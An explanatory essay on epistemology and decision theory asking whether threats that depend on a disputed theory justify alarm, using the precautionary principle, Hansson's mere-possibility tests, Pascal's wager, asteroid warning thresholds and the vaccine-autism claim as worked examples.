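# Whether a conceivable threat can justify alarm when its premise is disputed

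## What kind of argument moves from a disputed premise to alarm?

Some threats are real only if a disputed theory is true. People who raise such a threat urge others to fear it, warn of it or guard against it before anyone knows whether the theory is true. Whether they are right to do so is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, and for decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. Risk analysts, judges and safety agencies face it in practice.

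Two modern cases come up repeatedly. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, critics feared that it might make microscopic black holes that would grow and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses how courts should assess such fears. The second case is Roko's basilisk, which a user called Roko posted on the web forum LessWrong in 2010. It is the idea that a future superintelligent machine might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to create it.

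The problem is much older than either case. In 1662 Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole published a logic textbook, usually called the *Port-Royal Logic*, whose last chapters discuss what people should believe and fear when an event is merely possible. They describe a princess who heard that a falling roof had crushed some people, and who from then on would not enter a house until someone had inspected every roof in it. She thought everyone else imprudent. She was right that falling roofs kill people, but she ignored how seldom it happens. Her mistake was easy to correct by counting collapsed roofs, but when a threat depends on a disputed theory, there may be no cases to count.

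### The argument and its gaps

The theory or set of assumptions that must be true for a threat to be real is its framework. With F for the framework and H for the harm, the argument runs:

1. If F is true, H may follow.
2. Nobody has refuted F.
3. H would be terrible.
4. So we should be alarmed.

Every line needs more support than it usually gets. In the first line, "may" can mean anything from near certainty to a very small chance, and getting from F to H often requires further assumptions. For example, someone could accept that a collider can make black holes and still deny that they would grow. A disputed premise, meaning a claim in the argument that competent people reject or doubt, can therefore be either F itself or an assumption that links F to H.

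The second line describes the state of inquiry and leaves open whether F is true. Many theories that contradict one another remain unrefuted, often because nobody has tried to refute them. Arnauld and Nicole give the example of the King of China converting to Christianity. They write that it would be unreasonable to ask anyone to believe this happened solely because it is not impossible, since someone who claimed the opposite could give the same reason.

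The third line is usually the least controversial. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the larger a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be before people ought to take it seriously. It also answers critics who refuse to act on rough or contested probabilities, arguing that such probabilities are normal in risk management and that, where a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is an option that needs justification like any other. This is a fair reply to someone who demands proof, but the size of H cannot show that H is probable enough to meet even a low threshold.

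The conclusion that alarm is justified also depends on an unstated assumption that the response fits the danger. Fear may do nothing to reduce the harm, and a precaution may fail or do more harm than it prevents. Anyone who draws this conclusion has to say which response they mean and what good it would do.

### Conceivable, possible, plausible, probable

People who argue that a disputed threat is real often switch between four words with quite different standards. Something is conceivable if a person can imagine a situation that they believe would make it true. It is physically possible, which is the sense of "possible" that matters for most dangers, if it is consistent with the laws of nature. It is plausible if something known specifically supports it, such as a mechanism or a measurement. It is probable if the evidence makes it more likely than not.

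Water without hydrogen is conceivable, since a person who knows no chemistry can picture a glass of it. But it is not possible, because water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and a liquid without hydrogen would be some other liquid.

Arnauld and Nicole's example of something possible but not plausible is a child who pulls letters at random from a printer's case and happens to set the first twenty verses of Virgil's *Aeneid*. No law of nature forbids this, but nothing favours those verses over any other string of letters, and they think it foolish to bet even twenty sols, a trifling sum, to win a kingdom if it happens. Some versions of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protection against serious harm before the harm is proved, draw a similar line between the possible and the plausible. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*,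 quotes a formulation that applies where "a scientifically plausible mechanism exists" for a catastrophe. UNESCO's 2005 wording, reproduced in the New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle*, covers harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain".

The asteroid 2024 YR4 was a plausible danger but never a probable one. Astronomers spotted it in December 2024, and their measurements soon put its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 at 3.1 percent, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*. This peak estimate was a specific reason for concern, based on an observed orbit. By February 2025 further observations had ruled the impact out.

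A claim can be probable without being certain. Arnauld and Nicole suppose that 999 out of a thousand contracts signed by two notaries bear their true date. A reader who knows nothing else about such a contract should accept its date, but will occasionally be wrong.

### Why imagining a thing does not make it possible

Philosophers disagree about how much conceiving can establish, but none of the main positions gives much support to a frightening story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007), a survey of how people can know what is possible or necessary, starts from the observation that unrestricted imagination will produce all sorts of impossible things, such as transparent iron. Stephen Yablo compares conceiving with seeing. In his view, what we imagine appears possible to us, and that appearance counts as evidence until something defeats it.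 He concedes that this evidence is more doubtful than that of the senses, since people understand far better how sight goes wrong than how judgments of possibility do.

David Chalmers ties conceivability to possibility more closely, claiming that any ideally conceivable statement is possible in at least one sense. To conceive of something ideally, someone must be free of all cognitive limitations and must imagine, coherently and in enough detail, a situation that makes the statement true. Critics doubt that human beings ever meet that standard. Chalmers's sense of possibility also includes situations that violate the laws of nature, so a coherent story about a world with different physics does not describe a danger to people in this one.

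Chalmers also separates this positive kind of conceiving from a negative kind, which is only the inability to rule something out by reasoning. Negative conceivability often comes from ignorance. For example, someone who finds water without hydrogen conceivable may not know what water is. Someone who says "Nobody has refuted F" is pointing to much the same inability to rule something out. Peter van Inwagen thinks people should withhold judgment about possibilities remote from ordinary experience, as sensible people do about objects too far away to see well. This reason for restraint applies with some force to exotic frameworks.

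The word "possible" is also ambiguous. It can refer to what could in fact happen or to what a body of information leaves open, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* calls epistemic possibility. A detective who says early in a case that the butler could have done it means that the evidence so far does not exclude him. That can be true even if the butler was in the gazebo at the time and could not have done it. Conversely, we may already know that something did not happen even though it could have.

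Mathematics offers the clearest example of something that seems possible but isn't. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the count of prime numbers stays very close to a certain estimate. For 167 years, nobody could rule out a counterexample. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model proved the conjecture, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Since mathematical truths are necessary, a counterexample had never actually been possible.

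Philosophers disagree about whose information counts. Ian Hacking imagined the mate of a salvage ship who misreads an old log and announces that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody aboard knows otherwise, but a careful reading of the log would show that the ship went down at least thirty miles further south, and Hacking judged the mate's statement false. If he is right, "it might happen, for all I know" is a poor ground for alarm when the speaker could check and has not, or when specialists already have the answer. In the argument above, the second line supports at most the claim that something is possible for all we know, but listeners tend to hear the "may" in the first line as meaning that it is possible in fact.

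### Credence and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is about as likely as drawing the one marked ball from a bag of ten. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that it will occur.

Arnauld and Nicole work through a small case. Ten players put in one crown each, and one of them takes the whole pot. Each player has one chance in ten of gaining nine crowns and nine chances in ten of losing one:

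(0.1 × 9) + (0.9 × −1) = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0

The game is fair, but a player who considered only the prize would think it a bargain, and one who considered only the likely loss would refuse to play. The princess considered only the possible loss and ignored its probability.

Arnauld and Nicole argue that fear of a harm should be proportionate to both its size and its probability. They apply this rule to people who panic at thunder, although by their estimate lightning kills hardly one person in two million. They make an exception for infinite goods and evils, by which they mean salvation and damnation. If a harm H can come about only when a disputed framework F is true, nobody's credence in H should exceed their credence in F, and each doubtful step from F to H should lower it further. So a person who says that F is probably false but that H is nearly certain has assigned inconsistent probabilities,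 whatever the physics or philosophy behind F.

### What people do when they are alarmed

In everyday use, "alarm" can mean believing in a harm, fearing it, investigating it, warning others about it or acting against it. The word is clearer if it covers only fear, public warning and protective action beyond ordinary care. Under that definition, a person can support investigating a harm without being alarmed.

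People need evidence that a harm is probable to believe it will happen, but they can fear it on much weaker grounds. David Hume observed in *Of the direct passions*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that an evil "barely conceiv'd as possible" can produce fear if it is great enough, and that people tremble at the edge of a precipice even when they know they are perfectly safe. He was explaining what causes fear and did not claim that it is always reasonable. His examples count against treating one's own fear as evidence of danger, because people can feel the same fear whether a danger is likely, remote or absent.

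Investigation asks for the least. It can be worth starting on a hint, provided that it is cheap and the answer would change what people do. Warning costs more, since it frightens people and uses up the credibility of whoever issues it. How much evidence protective action needs depends on the action. Planners who deal with asteroids have put figures on these differences. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a forum of space agencies known as SMPAG, set them out in *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018):

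| Response | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | above 1% | above 10 metres | no limit given |
| Planning a space mission | above 1% | above 50 metres | within 50 years |
| Preparing on the ground | above 10% | above 20 metres | within 20 years |

SMPAG describes the one percent threshold for warnings as a compromise between being "overly alarmist" and warning too late. The threshold for space missions is equally low because they need decades of lead time. The threshold for preparation on the ground is higher because planners must first know roughly where the object would fall, which they can work out only once the orbit is better known. Acting at any of these thresholds doesn't require believing that the asteroid will hit.

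Asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres across, crossed the thresholds for a warning and for mission planning but stayed well below the one for preparing on the ground. It prompted the International Asteroid Warning Network's first threat communication, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). After the danger to the Earth had passed, a 4 percent chance of a strike on the Moon remained. Astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 to observe the asteroid again, but a team found two short windows in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might detect it. ESA reports that the images ruled out a lunar impact too.

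### Three ways to dispute a premise

The asteroid thresholds work because everyone concerned accepts the theory of orbits and the same method for getting from observations to a percentage. When the premise itself is disputed, there may be no such method, and whether alarm is justified depends a good deal on why people disagree.

Sometimes experts read the same evidence differently. Arnauld and Nicole discuss whether Pope Sylvester baptised the emperor Constantine at Rome. Cardinal Baronius thought he did, but several other Catholic scholars preferred the account of Eusebius, who wrote much closer to the event. Both accounts were possible, and the two sides agreed that what mattered was how reliable each witness was and who else had reported the event. In a dispute like this, an outsider can estimate how likely each account is by weighing the evidence or the experts' opinions. A new document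 could change that estimate, and further investigation is likely to be useful.

In other cases the theory is unfinished. Physicists may agree about every measurement so far and still not know what happens where gravity and quantum mechanics both matter, because no complete theory joins the two. Fears about black holes at the collider drew on that gap, and *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* notes that physicists had published no figure for the odds of disaster. Any such figure would have been conditional, because an expert's calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable*. More data of the same kind may not help. Progress depends on developing the theory or finding an argument for safety that does not rely on the missing part.

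The hardest disputes are those that nobody knows how to settle. Roko's basilisk depends on a view about how a rational agent should respond to another agent's predictions of its behaviour. Philosophers test such views against imagined cases and their own sense of what is reasonable, and they have no agreed experiment that would decide between them. A person's confidence in such a premise can therefore stay for years at the level set by a first impression. The advice to investigate first, which is good for an asteroid, then gives a worried person very little to do.

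## Is the mere possibility of harm a reason for precaution?

People who cannot settle a disputed premise sometimes argue that they do not need to, because the possibility of harm is reason enough to guard against it. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this a mere possibility argument, one that draws a conclusion about what to do solely from the fact that an act can lead to some outcome.

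Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, wrote about nanotechnology, the engineering of devices on the scale of molecules. Critics feared implants that control people's behaviour and machines that copy themselves until they replace the human race. Enthusiasts promised cheap solar energy and tiny devices that would attack cancer cells. Nobody knew whether any of this could be built, so risk analysts could not apply their methods, which estimate the probability of well-defined accidents. Each side noticed the guesswork in the other's predictions but played down the guesswork in its own.

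### What the argument looks like

The negative form of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not come about.
3. So A should not come about.

Someone might argue that nanotechnology can lead to a new means of mind control, which should not be developed, so nanotechnology should not be developed either. The same form of argument can support nanotechnology. It can lead to devices that clear blocked arteries, which should be developed, so nanotechnology should be too. Anyone who thinks the first argument is sufficient has no ground for rejecting the second, yet they lead to opposite decisions.

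Sometimes people say that something "can" happen when they could make a more precise claim. Hansson imagines someone warning a smoker that cigarettes can kill. The smoker replies that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk. The first speaker then answers that about half of all smokers die early because of smoking, so the argument no longer depends on mere possibility. People who fear self-copying machines have no comparable figure to cite.

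Even so, a bare possibility is occasionally reason enough for precaution. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him to stop, because it could be loaded. Nothing suggests that it is, but Hansson thinks it reasonable to heed the warning. The visitor loses nothing by putting the pistol down, and doing so carries no comparable danger. The example involves more than a bare possibility, though, because everyone knows that some pistols are loaded and what a loaded pistol does. The only open question is whether this one is loaded. Someone who fears a harm that depends on a disputed framework lacks that background knowledge.

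The same reasoning is much weaker when the act also has possible benefits. Suppose researchers are developing nanodevices that carry a drug to the organ that needs it, and a critic wants them to stop because the devices could turn out to be toxic after many years of use. The devices could also turn out to cure diseases better than any present treatment, and stopping the research would give up that possibility.

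More generally, people can invent these arguments without limit. Actions have unpredictable effects, so almost any act or failure to act could set off a social conflict that ends in a war. Hansson would leave such possibilities out of most decisions unless there is some reason to think them more credible for one option than for another. He warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody happens to have raised, and against picking those that support a view one already holds. Hansson argues in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that the selection is most likely to be skewed when rich or passionate campaigners are active on only one side.

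Some ethicists reply that a remote possibility at least deserves serious thought. Hansson quotes Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff, who point out that many things in daily use once seemed impossible or impractical, and suggest treating most predicted technologies as reasonable until someone proves otherwise. This is more modest than acting on every fear, but thinking also takes time that people could spend on something else. Hansson cites with approval critics who say that neuroethicists have written at length about machines that read or control minds and have neglected the personality changes that real brain implants may cause.

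### Looking for a rival possibility

Hansson proposes two tests for telling relevant possibilities from irrelevant ones. Anyone who applies them has to look for a possibility that points the other way. In the test of alternative effects, the rival is another effect of the same act, and the argument continues:

4. If A comes about, another effect B′ is no less plausible than B.
5. Bringing about B′ is at least as urgent as preventing B.
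6. So A should come about.

If B′ and B are equally urgent, the sixth line is too strong. Hansson notes that the rival argument then only cancels the original and leaves the choice open.

Hansson tries the test on the fear that armies could attack with flying robots the size of insects. Armies could equally use the robots to gather intelligence, and if better intelligence on both sides makes war less likely, the robots might prevent one. A critic can answer that terrorists could use them too, and a defender can reply that robot spies would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't resolve the dispute. He values the test because it makes both sides state their assumptions, such as the assumption that more efficient weapons make war more likely or more destructive.

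The fourth line is easier to satisfy than it may appear, because Hansson counts B′ as "not less plausible" even when nobody can tell whether B or B′ is more plausible. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether a bare possibility can guide a choice. But failing to see a difference in plausibility doesn't by itself give grounds to think there is none. An argument that fails this test gives no reason to avoid A, but its failure doesn't show that A is safe. If someone later finds evidence for B, the two possibilities will no longer be balanced.

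In the test of alternative causes, the rival is a harm that could happen without A:

4. If A does not come about, a harm B′ is no less plausible than B is with A.
5. Preventing B′ is at least as urgent as preventing B.
6. So A should come about.

B′ can be the same harm as B. Critics said that nanotechnology could create a "nano divide" between people with and without access to it. Hansson replies that any useful technology could do this, including whatever technologies would receive the money instead, and that the world already has such divides in sanitation and medicine. The test also applies to hopes. Nanotechnology might provide cheap ways to take salt out of seawater, but so might biotechnology, and until somebody outlines how nanotechnology would do it, the hope supports research in general and not nanotechnology in particular. One reply to fears about the Large Hadron Collider has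 a similar structure. Hansson notes that particles from space constantly strike the Earth with energies at least as high as the collider's.

### Five steps and a vaccine

In 2011 Hansson built both tests into a five-step procedure. An example he discusses in several places, the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, shows how they work. The claim originated in a 1998 article by Andrew Wakefield that is now known to rest on falsified data. Some campaigners have since retreated to the weaker claim that scientists cannot prove with absolute certainty that the vaccine never contributes to autism in anyone, and that parents should therefore treat it as a risk.

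The first step is to look for possibilities that point in different directions. The vaccine might cause autism or protect against it. Leaving a child unvaccinated might have grave effects of its own.

A scientific evaluation comes next and may refute some of these possibilities and make others more definite. Studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people have found no difference in autism rates, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. The danger of not vaccinating, however, is well documented. Measles can lead to subacute sclerosing panencephalitis, a fatal brain disease that begins with personality changes and ends in a vegetative state, and the vaccine protects against it.

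The third step applies the two tests. If the only remaining reason to suspect the vaccine is that an unknown mechanism might exist, there is equal reason to suspect everything else in a young child's life. Hansson mentions riding a merry-go-round, playing with a skipping rope and eating ice cream with strawberries. These are if anything slightly better candidates for a cause of autism than the vaccine, because no one has done large studies that count against them. It is also no less plausible that the vaccine protects against autism than that it causes it, so the claim that it causes autism fails both tests.

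The fourth step is to judge how serious the surviving possibilities are. Hansson's criteria are whether the thing is new, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it interferes with a complex system in balance. A high score on these criteria is not a reason to reconsider a claim that has already failed. In 1969 some scientists feared that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, would turn all the natural water on Earth into more of itself and end life. Polywater would have had the highest possible score on novelty and unlimited spread, but its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and researchers soon showed that it did not exist.

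Hansson calls the last step hypothetical retrospection. The person deciding imagines looking back from the end of each possible course of events, and asks whether the decision would be defensible given what they knew when they made it. In Hansson's example, someone can take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. A person who tosses the coin and loses has no apple, but can still defend having taken the chance. Parents who vaccinate a child can defend their choice in the same way whatever happens to the child afterwards, including a later diagnosis of autism. Parents who refuse because of a bare possibility would find their decision much harder to defend if their child then caught measles and died.

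Hansson admits that none of this makes it as certain as 1 + 1 = 2 that the vaccine is not to blame. He holds that it is enough to disregard the possibility in every practical decision, and the case supports him. But much of the evidence came from the second step, through studies of real children. When a threat depends on a framework that nobody knows how to check, the second step may produce no evidence, and more depends on whether people can think of rival possibilities and judge them fairly.

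### The catastrophe principle and the many gods

Someone could try to turn the mere possibility argument into a general rule for avoiding disasters. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, discuss such a rule, which the philosopher Neil Manson constructed to criticise it. Manson had found the same three parts in every version of the precautionary principle. The damage condition specifies the harm that calls for a response. The evidence condition, which he calls a knowledge condition, specifies how much people must know about whether an activity causes that harm. The remedy is what people should then do, from funding research to banning the activity completely.

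Manson's "catastrophe principle" results when the damage is a catastrophe and the evidence condition requires only that, for all anyone knows, the activity might cause it. The principle has the same structure as Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager. Turner and Hartzell read the wager as advice to take a precaution. On their reading, the mere possibility that unbelievers will suffer forever in an afterlife is reason enough to become a Christian.

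The best-known reply to Pascal is the many-gods objection. There may be a God who rewards people for fitting their beliefs to the evidence and severely punishes those who believe in order to stay safe. If the mere possibility of eternal suffering is a reason to believe, it is equally a reason not to. Manson makes the same objection to the catastrophe principle, because any precaution might itself eventually lead to a catastrophe. If a government closes a collider for fear of black holes, people might one day need the physics it would have revealed to avert some other disaster. The catastrophe principle therefore implies that the government should both close the collider and keep it running.

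If a defender limited the principle to remedies that cannot cause a catastrophe, it would never apply, because by the standard of bare possibility every remedy might cause one.

Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, criticizes the many-gods objection on the grounds that philosophers feel free to invent "gods with strange motivations", which safety engineers at nuclear power plants cannot do. An engineer does not disregard a known way for a pump to fail just because someone can imagine the failure saving the plant. This is reasonable because the engineer has evidence about how pumps fail, so the comparison helps a believer in some threat only if the believer has evidence too. Anyone who answers the objection by arguing that their god, or their catastrophe, is more credible than the invented rivals is no longer arguing from mere possibility and has to show what makes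 it more credible.

### From Rio to Wingspread

Governments and campaigners who appeal to the precautionary principle usually mean something less extreme than the catastrophe principle. The two most often quoted wordings come from the 1992 United Nations Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro and a 1998 conference at Wingspread of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reproduces both.

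| Part | Rio | Wingspread | Catastrophe principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | serious or irreversible damage | any harm to human health or the environment | a catastrophe |
| Evidence | a threat, without full scientific certainty | a threat, with some causal links not fully established | mere possibility |
| Remedy | do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | take precautionary measures | whatever would avert the catastrophe |

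The Wingspread wording is stronger because it calls for measures, while the Rio wording only rules out one excuse for not taking them. Turner and Hartzell observe that a company could take no precautions and still comply with the Rio wording, as long as it did not cite scientific uncertainty as its reason. The Wingspread group also placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, responds to the objection that the principle is either vacuous or irrational, depending on how it is interpreted. The catastrophe principle is an example of the irrational reading, and critics can cite the Rio Declaration as an example of the vacuous one. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, calls the declaration's wording little more than a truism, since no reasonable person would demand full certainty before taking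 cost-effective measures against serious damage. But in 1993 the tobacco company Philip Morris set up a supposedly independent organisation that demanded full scientific proof before any action on suspected dangers, including passive smoking. The principle also matters when other laws require officials to protect health. In 2018 the General Court of the European Union upheld restrictions on several pesticides, and parts of those restrictions would have had no legal basis without the principle.

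The Wingspread wording of the precautionary principle applies whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", but Turner and Hartzell ask what counts as a threat. If the slightest indication of the slightest harm is enough, the principle covers every risky activity. They also find it unclear which precautions the principle calls for. People could give up the activity, make the harm less likely, limit its severity or prepare in advance to repair it. Choosing the most effective of these requires some understanding of how the activity would cause the harm, which people lack in the cases the principle is meant for.

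### Why the threshold comes first

Defenders of the principle agree that fanciful dangers should not trigger it, so they add a de minimis threshold, a level of plausibility below which they ignore a possible harm. The name comes from a legal maxim that courts do not concern themselves with trifles. Henry Shue, a philosopher who writes about climate change, calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement".

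Many of them also accept a rule close to the one in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, that a greater harm needs less evidence. If that were the only rule, a large enough harm could lower the standard almost to nothing, which would in effect bring back the catastrophe principle. To prevent this, people have to apply the threshold first, by asking whether there are good grounds for taking the threat seriously, regardless of the size of the harm. They can require less further evidence for a greater harm only if the threat meets that threshold.

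Fears about 5G mobile networks show why a threat must be credible before its size counts. Some people believe that the networks seriously damage health, which would be an enormous harm because billions of people live near transmitters. The fear has no credible scientific basis, so it does not pass the threshold, however many people might suffer. If size could make up for missing evidence, there would be a strong argument for switching the networks off. Proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space might be different. If critics have good scientific grounds for thinking that this could go catastrophically wrong, governments can justifiably hold back even when the evidence is quite limited, because the possible harm is so large.

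Hansson gives a hypothetical case of a danger that does pass. Researchers mix a product containing nanoparticles into pig feed to help the animals absorb nutrients. Some of the pigs develop liver cancer, so the product never comes into general use. The same particles are an ingredient of some moisturising creams for babies. Toxicologists establish that the particles entered the pigs' blood through the small intestine. They find no sign that the particles can get through skin, but they have data only for healthy skin, not for infected or otherwise diseased skin. A safety agency has to decide what to do about the creams.

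Hansson thinks there is a reasonable case for taking the particles out of the creams, at least until more information comes in, even though no scientist could claim to know that the creams cause cancer. Several findings support the suspicion about these particles in particular, and the agency can say which experiment would settle the matter. No comparable evidence suggests that the particles protect babies, so the test of alternative effects does not cancel the worry. Parents can also easily do without one ingredient in a moisturiser.

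In Hansson's view, an agency that acts in such a case should use the same evidence as scientists and judge its strength the same way, differing only in how much evidence it requires before it acts. The agency can therefore withdraw the cream while believing that it is probably harmless. Adjusting the amount of evidence required is a better way to be cautious than adjusting one's beliefs. The philosopher Hans Jonas wanted people to heed prophecies of doom more than prophecies of bliss, and some writers have taken this as advice to give more weight to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety. Critics cited by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that this would distort people's picture of the world over time and might do more harm than good.

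Nanotechnology also gives an example of a danger that falls short of justifying precaution, "grey goo", the imagined result of tiny robots that copy themselves without stopping. Known facts about asbestos give some support to the idea that inhaled nanoparticles might be harmful, though nobody can yet call this probable. But the grey goo story depends on a kind of self-replication that may not be possible at all. The disputed premise is the framework itself, and there is no observed harm comparable to the sick pigs.

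### Acting without probabilities

A threat can be plausible without a known probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle, which requires the scientific arguments for a threat to meet standards such as coherence, explanatory power and analogy with known cases. Resnik accepts that a threat can meet these standards even if people consider it almost impossible. His threshold therefore concerns the quality of the arguments and cannot be stated as a percentage.

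One way to choose without probabilities is the maximin rule: look at the worst outcome of each option and pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, it is far too cautious. The encyclopedia gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 units of value and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option to avoid losing a single unit in the worst case, and gives up the chance of eight more. Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

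- People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

The last condition, that the outcome be realistic, is again a de minimis threshold. It may seem puzzling how people can tell that an outcome is realistic if they cannot use probabilities. The usual answer is that they have some evidence, even though the probabilities are too vague to calculate with. Combining a vague estimate with doubts about the model behind it is a separate problem.

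Shue argues that people should set aside the question of how probable a harm is once three conditions hold. The possible losses must be massive. People must understand the mechanism that would cause them and see that the conditions for it are building up. And prevention must not cost too much, given the size of the losses and the other demands on the same resources. The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet comes close to meeting the first two conditions. It could eventually raise sea levels by about 3.3 metres, and scientists understand in outline how warming would cause it, but they cannot say when the ice sheet would reach the point of no return.

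These conditions permit action when the odds are unknown, but they do little to help someone whose framework is disputed. If competent people doubt that the mechanism exists, nobody can claim to understand it well. Requiring a well-understood mechanism for every threat may be too strict. The pigs with liver cancer would be a reason for concern even if no toxicologist could explain how they got it. For a long time, regulators did too little about asbestos because nobody had proved its link to lung disease, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. Observed harm can take the place of a mechanism, but a threat with neither is unlikely to meet any reasonable version of the threshold.

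Even a well-supported threat may not settle what to do. Insecticides poison farm workers and damage the environment, but giving them up can lead to crop failures and more malaria. There is good evidence for both dangers, and the precautionary principle alone cannot decide between them.

### Is the threshold arbitrary?

Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can say how much evidence of harm the precautionary principle should require. If it requires very little, every activity counts as a threat. If it requires a lot, it no longer applies to the uncertain dangers it is meant for. They conclude that making the principle precise also makes it less plausible.

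Many rules for acting on incomplete evidence share this difficulty. A building inspector has to decide how worn a lift cable must be before closing the lift, and the asteroid planners at SMPAG described their one percent line for public warnings as a compromise. People can disagree about exactly where a line should go and still agree that the 5G fear is below it and the baby cream above it. A more serious worry is that a danger just above the line would get a full response, while a much worse one with slightly weaker evidence would get none. Research partly addresses this, because cheap studies of a threat are still reasonable when the evidence doesn't justify protective measures, and they may show more clearly which side of the line the threat belongs on.

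Stefánsson has a more technical objection. Most defenders of the principle accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits. For example, most people support research on artificial intelligence because it could bring benefits like better medical diagnosis, even if they have heard warnings that it could end in catastrophe. Stefánsson argues that to allow such trade-offs, the principle must let people ignore either small differences in catastrophic risk or any catastrophic risk below a fixed level. He proves that each version leads to problems. His proofs require only that people can rank outcomes as more or less likely, but numbers make them easier to follow.

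Suppose first that a planner ignores differences in risk of less than half a percentage point. Policy X carries a 1.0 percent risk of catastrophe, Y carries 1.4 percent and Z carries 1.8 percent. Y brings large benefits that X lacks, and Z brings large benefits that Y lacks. Since each step adds only 0.4 points of risk, the planner judges Y at least as good as X, and Z at least as good as Y. But Z is 0.8 points riskier than X, so the principle requires the planner to prefer X to Z. These preferences violate transitivity, which requires anyone who judges Z at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as X, to judge Z at least as good as X.

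Suppose instead that the planner overlooks any risk below 1 percent. Four farm chemicals each carry an independent 0.3 percent risk of the same catastrophe, and each is useful enough to approve. Together they carry a risk of about 1.2 percent, so the planner should reject the four as a package after approving each one, even if the chemicals do not interact. Stefánsson points out that the planner could avoid this only by considering at the outset every chemical that anyone will ever submit, which is impossible.

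Steel defended the principle against an earlier proof by Martin Peterson, which assumed that some gain in ordinary benefits could exactly offset a given increase in catastrophic risk. Steel objected that people who can only sort outcomes into rough classes, such as "good" and "catastrophic", cannot find the exact point of balance. Stefánsson accepts that this may be right and rebuilds the proof on a weaker assumption, that some gain can at least make up for some increase in risk. Boyer-Kassem objects that catastrophes may be so bad that no improvement in ordinary outcomes makes up for a greater chance of one. This objection avoids the proof's conclusion, but anyone who accepts it must refuse every such trade-off, a position that many defenders of the principle reject as a caricature of their view.

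Another way out is to use the principle less widely. The proofs do not cover cases in which people cannot rank the possible outcomes by likelihood. Stefánsson thinks this almost never happens, although some disputes about frameworks may come closer to it than disputes about chemicals do. His results also do not affect versions of the principle that govern what people should believe or how they should set up a decision. The wider question of whether to ignore tiny probabilities as a general rule of choice arises even without the precautionary principle.

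The proofs also do not affect the main reason for dismissing the vaccine claim. Hansson sets it aside because an opposite possibility is just as plausible, and even a hundred such pairs would give no reason on balance to refuse a vaccine. The risks from the four chemicals all point the same way, so they add up, and a regulator who dismisses small risks of this kind has to keep a running total.

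## How should doubt about the premise change the estimate of danger?

A regulator who keeps a running total of small risks needs a figure for each one. When a risk is real only under a disputed framework, that figure has to allow for two separate doubts: whether the framework is true, and whether the harm would follow if it were. The law of total probability combines them. With F for the framework and H for the harm:

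P(H) = P(H given F) × P(F) + P(H given not-F) × P(not-F)

P(F) is a person's credence in the framework. P(H given F) is the credence they would have in the harm if they were certain the framework was true. The first product covers every way the harm could happen if F is true, and the second every way it could happen if F is false.

Suppose a physicist has a credence of 2 percent in a speculative theory. She thinks that an experiment has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster if the theory is true, and no chance if it is false. Then:

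P(H) = (0.05 × 0.02) + (0 × 0.98) = 0.001

The overall chance of disaster is one in a thousand. A newspaper that reported only the 5 percent chance, which assumes the theory is true, would overstate the danger by a factor of fifty. But a colleague who dismissed the danger because the theory is probably false would treat one in a thousand as zero, which is a serious mistake if the disaster is large enough.

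The estimated danger is proportional to the credence in F. At a credence of 0.2 percent, the danger is one in ten thousand, and at 20 percent it is one in a hundred. People who disagree that much about the theory will disagree just as much about the danger, even if they agree on what the experiment would do.

The example also assumes that the experiment cannot cause the disaster if the theory is false. That assumption is easy to get wrong, because many harms can happen in several ways. If the experiment had a 0.5 percent chance of causing the disaster even with the theory false, the total chance would be 0.59 percent, and refuting the theory would lower it only to 0.5 percent.

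### When other frameworks bear on the same harm

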